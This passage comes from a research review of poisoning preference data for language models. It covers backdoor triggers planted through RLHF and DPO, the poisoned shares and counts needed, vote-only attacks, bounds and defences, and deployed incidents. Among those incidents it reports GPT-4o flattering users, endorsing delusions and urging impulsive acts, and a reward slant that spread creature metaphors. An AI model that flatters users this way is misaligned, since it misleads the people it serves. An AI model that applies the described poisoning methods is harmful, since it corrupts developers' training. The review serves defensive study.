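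Their 5% result does not fit easily with that of Rando and Tramèr, who included the poisoned data in the supervised stage for convenience but report that the attack also works without this step. The two teams used different models, triggers and measures of success, so 5% is better treated as a rough guide than as a threshold. Later clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive clean DPO and clean reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though they did not poison the rewards.

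### Attacks on DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so the attacker's labels affect the policy directly. Experimental results are mixed on whether this makes DPO easier to poison than full RLHF.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. It compared an attacker who could corrupt only a random set of comparisons with one who had inside access to the dataset and the model, and could choose the comparisons that would do the most damage. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models against an attacker who could rewrite a small part of a preference dataset so that a trigger made the model mention a certain brand or political subject. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a dataset that improves test scores,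 which gives developers a reason to use it. The version for DPO was meant to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up.

| Study | Method and attacker | Poisoned share | Effect when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Full RLHF, random comparisons | About 5% | Harmful answers began to appear |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Full RLHF, random comparisons only | 5% | No meaningful effect |
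| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO, random comparisons only | 2% | Harmful answers to all requests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random comparisons | 4% (about 1,700) | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, comparisons chosen with inside access | 0.5% (about 212) | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO, rewritten responses | 3% | Target mentioned 0.7 to 82 percentage points more often, depending on the model |
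| Wu and colleagues | DPO, supplied dataset | 10% | Intended behaviour in 7% and 30% of answers |

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% of preference data needed to poison DPO with the 4% or more needed for full RLHF. Most of that difference came from the attacker's inside access, since a random attacker without it needed 4% to 5% against DPO too. The most damaging comparisons also differed from model to model, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two models tested, so an outsider could not easily find them by practising on a public model.

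The number of passes through the data also mattered. The harmfulness scores in the table come from Llama 2 after five passes, with GPT-4 as the judge. After two passes, the insider's 0.5% produced a score of 2.1, close to the 2.0 from random poisoning at the same rate. Without a trigger, the insider had to corrupt 25% of the comparisons to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random. This result is reassuring about attempts to make a model worse in general, since honest raters directly contradict those labels.

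Sanderson and colleagues provide better evidence that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than full RLHF, because they tested both methods against the same kind of attacker. In their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack on DPO succeeded with 2% of the comparisons poisoned, while the attack on full RLHF failed with 5% poisoned.

Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning varied widely between models. With the same 3% of poisoned data, the average increase in mentions was 0.7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Yi model and 82 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The increase fell from 67 points in the 7-billion version of Llama 2 to 12 in the 13-billion version, but rose from 31 points in the 7-billion version of Qwen 2.5 to 78 in the 14-billion version. The effect also depended on the target. In the smaller Llama 2, mentions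 of Tesla rose by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96.

In a second test, they poisoned 5% of another dataset to make answers worse when the trigger was present. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by no more than 12. Related cues that were not in the poisoned data sometimes triggered the planted behaviour too, so a developer who found and removed one trigger might leave others working.

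For a given model and target, mentions grew roughly exponentially with the poisoning rate. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, the fitted curve is

log(frequency) = 143 × rate − 7.4.

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency of Tesla mentions by about four. The model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poisoning and in about 4.5% when 3% of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this curve predicts an increase of only 15%, from 0.06% of answers to 0.07%. That is evidence against Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even minimal poisoning can substantially change a model.

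The highest poisoning rate produced the weakest result. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pairs, and the intended behaviour appeared in 30% of answers from a Pythia model and 7% from a Qwen model, up from 1% in both. Yet both models had learned the poisoned preferences, since they assigned a higher probability to the poisoned response than to the clean one in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs.

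The researchers suspect this gap arises because DPO rewards only the difference between two responses. Training can therefore make even the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer, and in the paper's main experiments it produced the intended behaviour 82% to 100% of the time. But those experiments used other models and tasks, and the team ran each configuration only once.

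### Ordinary users as attackers

All of these attackers could alter a dataset or worked as raters. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote responses up or down, but cannot write the responses. The researchers simulated a developer who trains on such votes. They mainly used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO, a training method that learns from votes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

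The votes greatly changed Zephyr's answers to multiple-choice questions with two options. It chose a false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time before this training and 51% to 65% of the time afterward, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Zephyr's score on a test of general knowledge did not fall meaningfully.

The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. A score of 51% on a two-option question also means the model is close to undecided, which is very different from stating the false claim unprompted.

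Insecure code was the exception. After the standard attack, 60% of the model's open-ended programming answers contained a planted security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to write than to teach it a new fact. Similarly, the attack in *Best-of-Venom* worked best when the policy already produced the intended mentions.

The researchers also tested an attacker who could insert training examples directly. With the same 10% of 2,000 examples, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers. Being unable to write the responses was therefore a serious handicap for the user, at least in planting a false fact.

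The paper reports that the attack has comparable effects under DPO, but the figures it gives for DPO are far smaller, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The results show that votes alone can change what a model says. They give good reason to worry about subtle changes, such as less secure code, but are much weaker evidence that a few hundred votes could make a chatbot spread an invented story.

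### How realistic the conditions are

Most of these experiments used public datasets, whose responses came from older models rather than the one being trained. A company that collects fresh comparisons might be easier to attack, because malicious raters could adapt their prompts to the current model, or harder, because the company could notice strange behaviour between rounds and stop. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters in the tests of full RLHF and 32 billion in the tests of DPO.

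The experiments also left out the quality checks that a careful developer would make. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody looked for malicious labels. They point out that harmful prompts alone would not be suspicious, because developers ask raters to write them to teach the model to refuse. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned responses were very similar to the originals, so simple filters would probably miss them. A second rater might still question a label that favours an obviously harmful answer, but most projects have paid for only one rater per comparison.

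Poisoning 5% of the data becomes less practical as more people share the labelling. About 20 people supplied some 80% of the 162,000 comparisons for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, so each of them provided about 4% on average. One of them could have come close to 5% alone, but only by corrupting almost every label they gave. If thousands of people contribute equally, an attacker would need dozens of accomplices or many false accounts.

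### Rate or number

That reasoning assumes the attacker has to control a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset gives no protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to attack a model during pretraining, when an attacker might place documents on the public web. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

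They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One plausible reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model that the attacker's answer is wrong.

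Souly and colleagues did not test RLHF, since they did not poison any comparisons or train a reward model on poisoned data. They also did not check whether the backdoors would survive realistic later training, though they found that further clean pretraining gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language.

The evidence from preference training is limited and mixed. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the result comes from multiple-choice questions and a training method without a reward model.

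Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion from experiments with full RLHF. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, the policy was trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts. The backdoor was still weaker than after a single pass at 5%, which included about 2,130. They took this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples. But the reward model in the 3% run was also less thoroughly poisoned, with 38% accuracy on triggered inputs compared with 28% at 5%, and that difference alone could explain the weaker backdoor. All their comparisons used one dataset of fixed size, so a higher rate always meant more poisoned examples too.

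A direct test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed, add more and more clean ones, and run both stages of RLHF each time. In a dataset as large as the one behind Llama 2, with 1.4 million comparisons, an attack that must poison a fixed 5% of the data would require about 71,000 poisoned comparisons. An attack that needs only the number in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, however large the dataset, would require about 2,100, or 0.15%. At two minutes per comparison, one rater working full-time would need more than a year for the first attack and about two weeks for the second.

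## What theorems say about corrupted labels, and the defences built on them

Theoretical and experimental results appear to conflict on whether a bigger dataset protects a model from poisoning. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many comparisons added to an honest dataset would be enough to make the trained policy match one of the attacker's choosing. The number given by their formulas grows in proportion to the number of honest comparisons. Souly and colleagues, however, found that the same small number of poisoned documents was enough at every dataset size.

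Both results can hold because the attackers want different things. To change a model's behaviour in general, an attacker must outweigh the honest data, but few honest labels contradict a behaviour that appears only after a rare cue.

### Outvoting honest labels or avoiding them

Suppose an honest dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker, and 700 favour the warm one. To make the reward model give the warm reply only a 30% chance of winning, an attacker has to add 1,333 comparisons that favour the blunt reply, since 700 is 30% of the new total of 2,333. If the honest dataset were a thousand times larger, the attacker would have to add a thousand times as many.

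Now suppose the attacker wants the blunt reply to win only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and the reward model has a parameter t that shifts the score gap whenever the phrase appears. No honest comparison contains the phrase, so honest data has no direct effect on t. Only regularization limits t, through a penalty on large parameters that is commonly added to the loss, here t²/2. For the blunt reply to win 90% of the time, the gap has to move from 0.85 in favour of the warm reply to 2.2 against it, a change of about 3. When t reaches 3, each poisoned comparison still pushes it up with a force of 0.1, the warm reply's chance of winning, and the penalty pushes it back with a force of 3. The forces balance at about 30 poisoned comparisons, whether the dataset holds 1,000 honest ones or a million.

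The formulas from Nika and colleagues fit this explanation. When there is no honest data, which is effectively the case for a secret phrase, the number of comparisons needed depends only on the regularization and on the parameters that produce the target policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model worse in general took far more poisoned data than planting a backdoor, which also fits. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* worked without a trigger, probably because few honest comparisons involved the company or group that the attacker wanted the model to mention, so few contradicted the poisoned ones.

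Unlike the model in this example, real models use the same parameters for many prompts, so honest data can affect t indirectly. The example also covers only the fitting of labels, not the finished policy, which Rando and Tramèr found much harder to corrupt than the reward model.

Nika and colleagues did not prove that an attacker must add an amount proportional to the honest data. Their proportional formulas are upper bounds, meaning that this many comparisons are always enough for an attacker who knows the whole training process and can write responses with any features they like. They also proved a lower bound for DPO, which is roughly

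3.6 × λ × (distance from the starting model to the target)² − n,

where λ is the strength of the regularization and n is the number of honest comparisons. If λ is 1 and the distance is 10, the bound falls below zero once there are about 360 honest comparisons, and it then rules nothing out.

They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to full RLHF, as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. Sanderson and colleagues, however, found DPO easier to poison in their experiments. The theoretical comparison depends on the same lower bound, so it supports no conclusion about large datasets. It also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the poisoned reward model, but in a real training run the policy may rarely produce the answer the attacker wants to reward.

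### How far a flipped label can move a model

A limit is easier to prove for an attacker who can reverse existing labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this case for DPO on a fixed dataset. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which every response has a fixed list of features and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

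Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the chance that the model currently gives to the rater's choice. The comparison contributes −(1 − p)βv to the gradient. If an attacker flips the label, the contribution becomes pβv. The difference is

pβv − (−(1 − p)βv) = βv.

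The p cancels, so flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The proof assumes that each feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β.

Training on the poisoned data settles where the total gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the honest data's loss at the attacker's target. To make training settle there, the flips have to cancel g, so

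number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

In the same example of 1,000 comparisons, let β = 1 and let the starting model write both replies equally often. The warm reply has a single feature of 1, and the blunt reply has −1. The attacker wants a policy that writes the warm reply 30% of the time instead of 70%. At that target, the honest labels include 400 more votes for the warm reply than the policy predicts, and each vote counts for 2, so ‖g‖ is 800, ignoring regularization. The attacker must therefore flip at least 800/2 = 400 labels. In this case 400 are also enough, because they change the vote for the warm reply from 700–300 to 300–700. With a million honest comparisons in the same proportions, the attacker would need to flip 400,000.

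The loss adds up all the comparisons, so g grows with every honest label that contradicts the target. The value of g is zero at the policy that honest training would produce and can be small for targets nearby, so the bound gives little protection against subtle changes. The bound is also only a minimum number of flips, and even a large number may not reach the target if the available flips push in the wrong directions.

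Yang and colleagues also derived certificates, which are calculations that can rule out every attack of a given size on a given target. Let K be the number of labels the attacker can flip, B the largest shift that any single flip causes, and μ the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No choice of K flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero if

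(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

When B is 2, 100 flips can shift the gradient by up to 200 if μ is 1, but by no more than about 91 if μ is 0.2, because many of the shifts partly cancel or point in unrelated directions. A large dataset usually contains some near-duplicates, which push μ close to 1. A second certificate measures how strongly the shifts line up as a whole, so one pair of near-duplicates doesn't loosen its bound much.

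A dataset that passes either test is safe from that attack whatever method the attacker uses, but one that fails both is not necessarily vulnerable. Developers would also have to specify the target policy in advance, and an attacker might be satisfied with a different policy that does just as much harm. The calculation needs g, which comes from honest labels, so a certificate can show how much later tampering a trusted dataset could withstand, but it can't show that a dataset is safe if someone may already have poisoned it. The guarantee does not carry over directly to policies that are not log-linear, including neural networks in which all the weights are trained, because the shift caused by flipping a label generally changes during training.

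### Correcting random mistakes

The simplest defence treats bad labels as random errors and adjusts the loss to compensate. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assumed that each label has the same known chance e, below one half, of being reversed. If L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss when the label marks response w as preferred to response l, they wanted a corrected loss C that, averaged over the random reversals, equals the loss on the true labels.

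If w is truly better, the label says so with probability 1 − e and says the opposite with probability e. If l is truly better, the chances are reversed. This gives two conditions:

(1 − e) C(w, l) + e C(l, w) = L(w, l)

e C(w, l) + (1 − e) C(l, w) = L(l, w)

Multiplying the first by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, eliminates C(l, w). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

C(w, l) = [(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

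With e = 0.1, this is 1.125 L(w, l) − 0.125 L(l, w). If nine of ten labels on pairs like this one are right and one is flipped, the nine add up to 10.125 L(w, l) − 1.125 L(l, w), and the flipped one adds 1.125 L(l, w) − 0.125 L(w, l). The total is 10 L(w, l), the same as for ten correct labels with the uncorrected loss L.

The correction makes learning less efficient. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds for log-linear policies, reaching the same quality takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many when e is 0.1 and 25 times when it is 0.4.

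They tested the method on film reviews, using a separate model's rating of how positive each review was as the truth. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 10,000 comparisons after randomly flipping 40% of them. The scores below are average rewards, out of a maximum of about 1.

| Method | Honest labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
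| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Nobody knows the true error rate in Anthropic's public comparisons, so they tried four values of e and got the best results with 0.1. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as the judge, training improved the win rate by 51% with the corrected loss and by 46% with ordinary DPO.

The derivation fails if the errors are not spread evenly. Suppose an attacker flips 1,000 labels out of 10,000, all on prompts that contain a secret phrase. The overall flip rate is still 10%, but it is 100% on those prompts and zero everywhere else. For a prompt with the phrase, the corrected loss is 1.125 L(l, w) − 0.125 L(w, l), which pushes the model toward the wrong answer harder than the ordinary loss would. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction when a label is flipped and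 rely on correct labels being more common, but prompts with the secret phrase have no correct labels.

Sincere disagreement also violates the assumption. If 30% of raters really prefer the blunt reply and a developer sets e to 0.1, the correction treats some of them as mistaken and raises the fitted probability that a rater prefers the warm reply from 70% to 75%.

### Planning for an attacker who chooses the labels

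Other methods allow the attacker to choose which labels to corrupt, and limit only how many. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker rewrite any share ε of the comparisons, including the responses. Its method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that are least likely under the model, refits it on the rest, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. It then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of the reward functions that remain plausible. This stops the policy from exploiting a high score that rests on little evidence.

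They proved limits on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one, and these limits depend on how thoroughly the data covers the situations that matter. Ignoring the other factors in the formulas, the loss grows almost in proportion to the corrupted fraction ε under the strongest coverage assumption, and with √ε or the fourth root of ε under weaker ones. For 1% corruption, these come to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. Collecting more data of the same quality does not remove this loss.

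These guarantees cover average performance in a linear model, and a backdoor can leave average performance almost unchanged. If one prompt in a million contains the secret phrase, a policy that misbehaves only on such prompts is nearly perfect by this measure. The first step may also miss the poisoned comparisons, because it discards labels to which the model gives a low probability, and once the model has learned the phrase, it gives the attacker's labels a high one.

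*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds a defence on the fixed shift described above. The size of the shift doesn't depend on which response is labelled as better, so a developer can calculate it for every comparison without knowing which labels are honest. The method removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of labels the attacker might have flipped. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

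Trimming removes the comparisons whose two responses differ most, which may also be the most informative. The proof accounts for this loss, and its general limit on the error is no better than the simplest limit for ordinary DPO without trimming. With N comparisons, K flips can shift the average gradient under ordinary DPO by at most the sum of the K largest individual shifts, divided by N. The limit for trimming includes that same amount, as the largest error that removing honest comparisons could cause, and adds an allowance for flips among the remaining comparisons. Trimming can therefore help only when losing the removed comparisons does less harm than this worst case allows. In tests on three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found hard trimming most useful when the attacker had concentrated on the high-impact comparisons.

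Each of these methods needs to be given the flip rate, the corrupted share or the attacker's budget, which a developer is unlikely to know. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) likewise assumes that the learning method receives an upper limit on the number of flips in advance. Guessing too low weakens the guarantee, and guessing too high sacrifices honest data.

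### Finding the bad labels

A developer can also try to detect and delete poisoned comparisons, for example by having several people judge each pair. If 5% of raters are malicious and three randomly assigned raters vote on every pair, malicious raters form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. A single malicious vote can still decide a pair on which the two honest raters disagree, and a filter that removes unusual votes also removes sincere minority views.

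Developers can check reward models against one another in a similar way, and Haider and colleagues published a framework in 2025 that uses consensus to limit malicious feedback. If a developer splits the data between the reward models at random, each model sees roughly the same share of poisoned comparisons and may learn the same backdoor, so agreement between them isn't evidence that the labels are clean. If the developer instead gives all of a rater's labels to the same reward model, a lone attacker can poison only that one, and its scores should differ from the others' when the secret phrase appears.

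Simple statistical filters have done badly against deliberate attacks. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested one on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned. The data consisted of example answers rather than comparisons between answers. The filter deleted the examples that were hardest for the model to learn. Deleting half the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half at random would. The poisoned examples taught the model to refuse, which was easier to learn than writing an answer, so they didn't stand out.

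*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested filters on poisoned preference pairs for image generation. Filters based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of the honest ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned, such a filter would catch at most about nine poisoned pairs and wrongly flag 495 honest ones.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the reward model's internal activity. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find which features were more active for chosen responses and which for rejected ones. GPT-4o rated how relevant the leading features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They then scored each comparison by how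 much safer the chosen response looked than the rejected one, deleted the lowest-scoring comparisons, and trained new reward models on the rest.

| Which 4% of comparisons they deleted | Safety score, 1 billion parameters | Safety score, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Chosen by reward score | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Chosen by *SAFER* | 94.2 | 96.5 |

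Using *SAFER* to delete comparisons cut the reward models' errors on the safety test by between a quarter and a third, and scores on ordinary chat also rose slightly. The gains are modest, since random deletion alone moved the scores by more than half a point. Deleting more than 4% of the comparisons gave smaller improvements, probably because it removed useful borderline cases.

Shi and colleagues worked with the ordinary noise in these datasets, so the results in the table do not show how well the method finds planted labels. It might do well against an attacker who marks harmful responses as better, because such labels should get low scores. It has no obvious way to catch an attacker who promotes a brand or inserts insecure code, unless someone knows to look for related features. The features also come from a reward model trained on the suspect data.

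### Separating the tasks

Some defences divide the annotation work differently and leave the training method unchanged. The attack that Rando and Tramèr studied requires the same person to put the secret phrase in a prompt and then mislabel the responses, so they suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Anthropic had not explored this split for its 2022 assistant because a single rater per prompt gave good results.

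Suppose 5% of workers are malicious and know the phrase, and the company assigns raters at random. A malicious rater then judges a malicious writer's prompt in only 0.25% of comparisons. In another 4.75%, an honest rater judges a prompt that contains the phrase and presumably picks the safer response. The dataset would contain 19 honest labels against the backdoor for each dishonest one in its favour, so the attacker would no longer have a cue that honest labels never contradict. Nobody has reported testing this on a trained model.

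The separation works less well for attacks that need no trigger, since a malicious rater can favour a brand on any prompt where the brand comes up. It is also hard to apply to votes from a product's users, who write their own prompts and judge the replies. A company would have to show those conversations to someone else, which raises privacy and cost problems.

Sanderson and colleagues note that an attacker has no preference data to poison where a task allows verifiable rewards. Their analysis assumes that the developer runs the training centrally and trusts whoever supplies the computing power. Someone who can alter the tests or the answer key could still change what the model learns.

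## What has been seen in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Nobody had attacked the system, and the update had done well in OpenAI's tests.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained its models at the time. It first trained them to imitate ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These covered whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes separately and then combined them.

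The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec discourages it, but the release process did not test for it. The company weighed a few experts' unease against the good results and released the model.

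The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea a user had, and users reported that it supported delusions. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

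OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It had also promised a choice of personalities, saying that one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

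### How honest votes can produce flattery

If users tend to reward agreement, collecting more votes doesn't correct that bias. Users also give a thumbs-up based on how a reply feels at the time, which may be long before they find out whether the advice was good.

A small change in the weight of such votes can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward model scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, while a score based on users' votes puts it 2 points above. If the votes have 30% of the total weight, the frank reply leads by 0.1 points, but at 40% the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, the best policy gives the flattering reply 27% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

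The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between pairs of responses, and how much people used the model. A model trained to win votes should score well on such a test. Holding back some votes for testing wouldn't have helped, because those votes would have contained the same preference for flattery.

The evidence that the votes caused the flattery is limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI does not report in either statement that it trained the same update without the votes. The explanation fits what Sharma and colleagues found about raters and agreeable answers, but the effects they measured were modest.

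The episode also doesn't show that preference training always produces this much flattery. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it withdrew this update because it was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version.

### Goblins

One of the personalities that OpenAI later offered led its models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI measured this only because it was investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

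The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often. OpenAI then found that a personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Responses with this personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

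OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was not. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as example answers in later training, which reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

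A badly designed reward caused the problem, not users' votes, and mentions of goblins are harmless. The case is still useful because OpenAI inspected the reward directly, so the evidence about the cause is stronger than for GPT-4o. It also shows that a slanted reward can change a model's behavior in situations where the developer never applied it, and that removing the reward may come too late to keep the slant out of the next model. A slight slant in medical or political advice would be much harder to find than the goblins, which were easy to search for once someone had noticed them.

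### Raters who use chatbots

Some people paid for human judgements have a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and applied it to the 46 summaries they received. It flagged between 15 and 21 of them (33% to 46%), depending on the confidence threshold. It flagged none of the summaries from the five workers who had typed theirs without pasting anything.

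A larger experiment followed on Prolific, the site that PRISM used to recruit participants. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that workers had used chatbots for about 28% of summaries when they received no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use a chatbot and showing the text as an image, which made it harder to copy, reduced this to 16%. Only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it. The summaries that seemed to come from a chatbot contained more of the essential keywords but were more alike.

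These figures probably overstate the problem for other tasks, because summarizing a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Later estimates vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. One participant's answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

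The best evidence on how often online research participants use ChatGPT comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It matched 712,930 submissions that 408 Prolific workers made between December 2022 and February 2026 with the ChatGPT histories they agreed to share. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and the share did not rise over time. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

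Preference data could be worse than this average, because workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer tasks and careful comparisons take time. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance does not check. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 that had visible instructions prohibiting AI and had received a payment decision. The 1% figure also excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers used too, but everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raised the figure. None of these studies observed the contractors who compare responses for AI companies.

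A few workers can affect more of the data in a small team, because each rater produces a larger share of the labels. If one of the main raters for Anthropic's 2022 assistant had used a chatbot to do all their work, a model would have produced about 4% of the labels.

If annotators use chatbots to produce their labels, the loss of quality might be small, because Lee and colleagues found that model labels worked about as well as human ones on short tasks. But the developer would be paying human prices for feedback from an AI model it had not chosen. The data would also be less useful for studying disagreement among people, because chatbot answers tend to resemble one another.

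### Votes on Arena

By May 2025, Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to its operator, then called LMArena (2025). Companies use its rankings for publicity, so they have a reason to want to rank higher.

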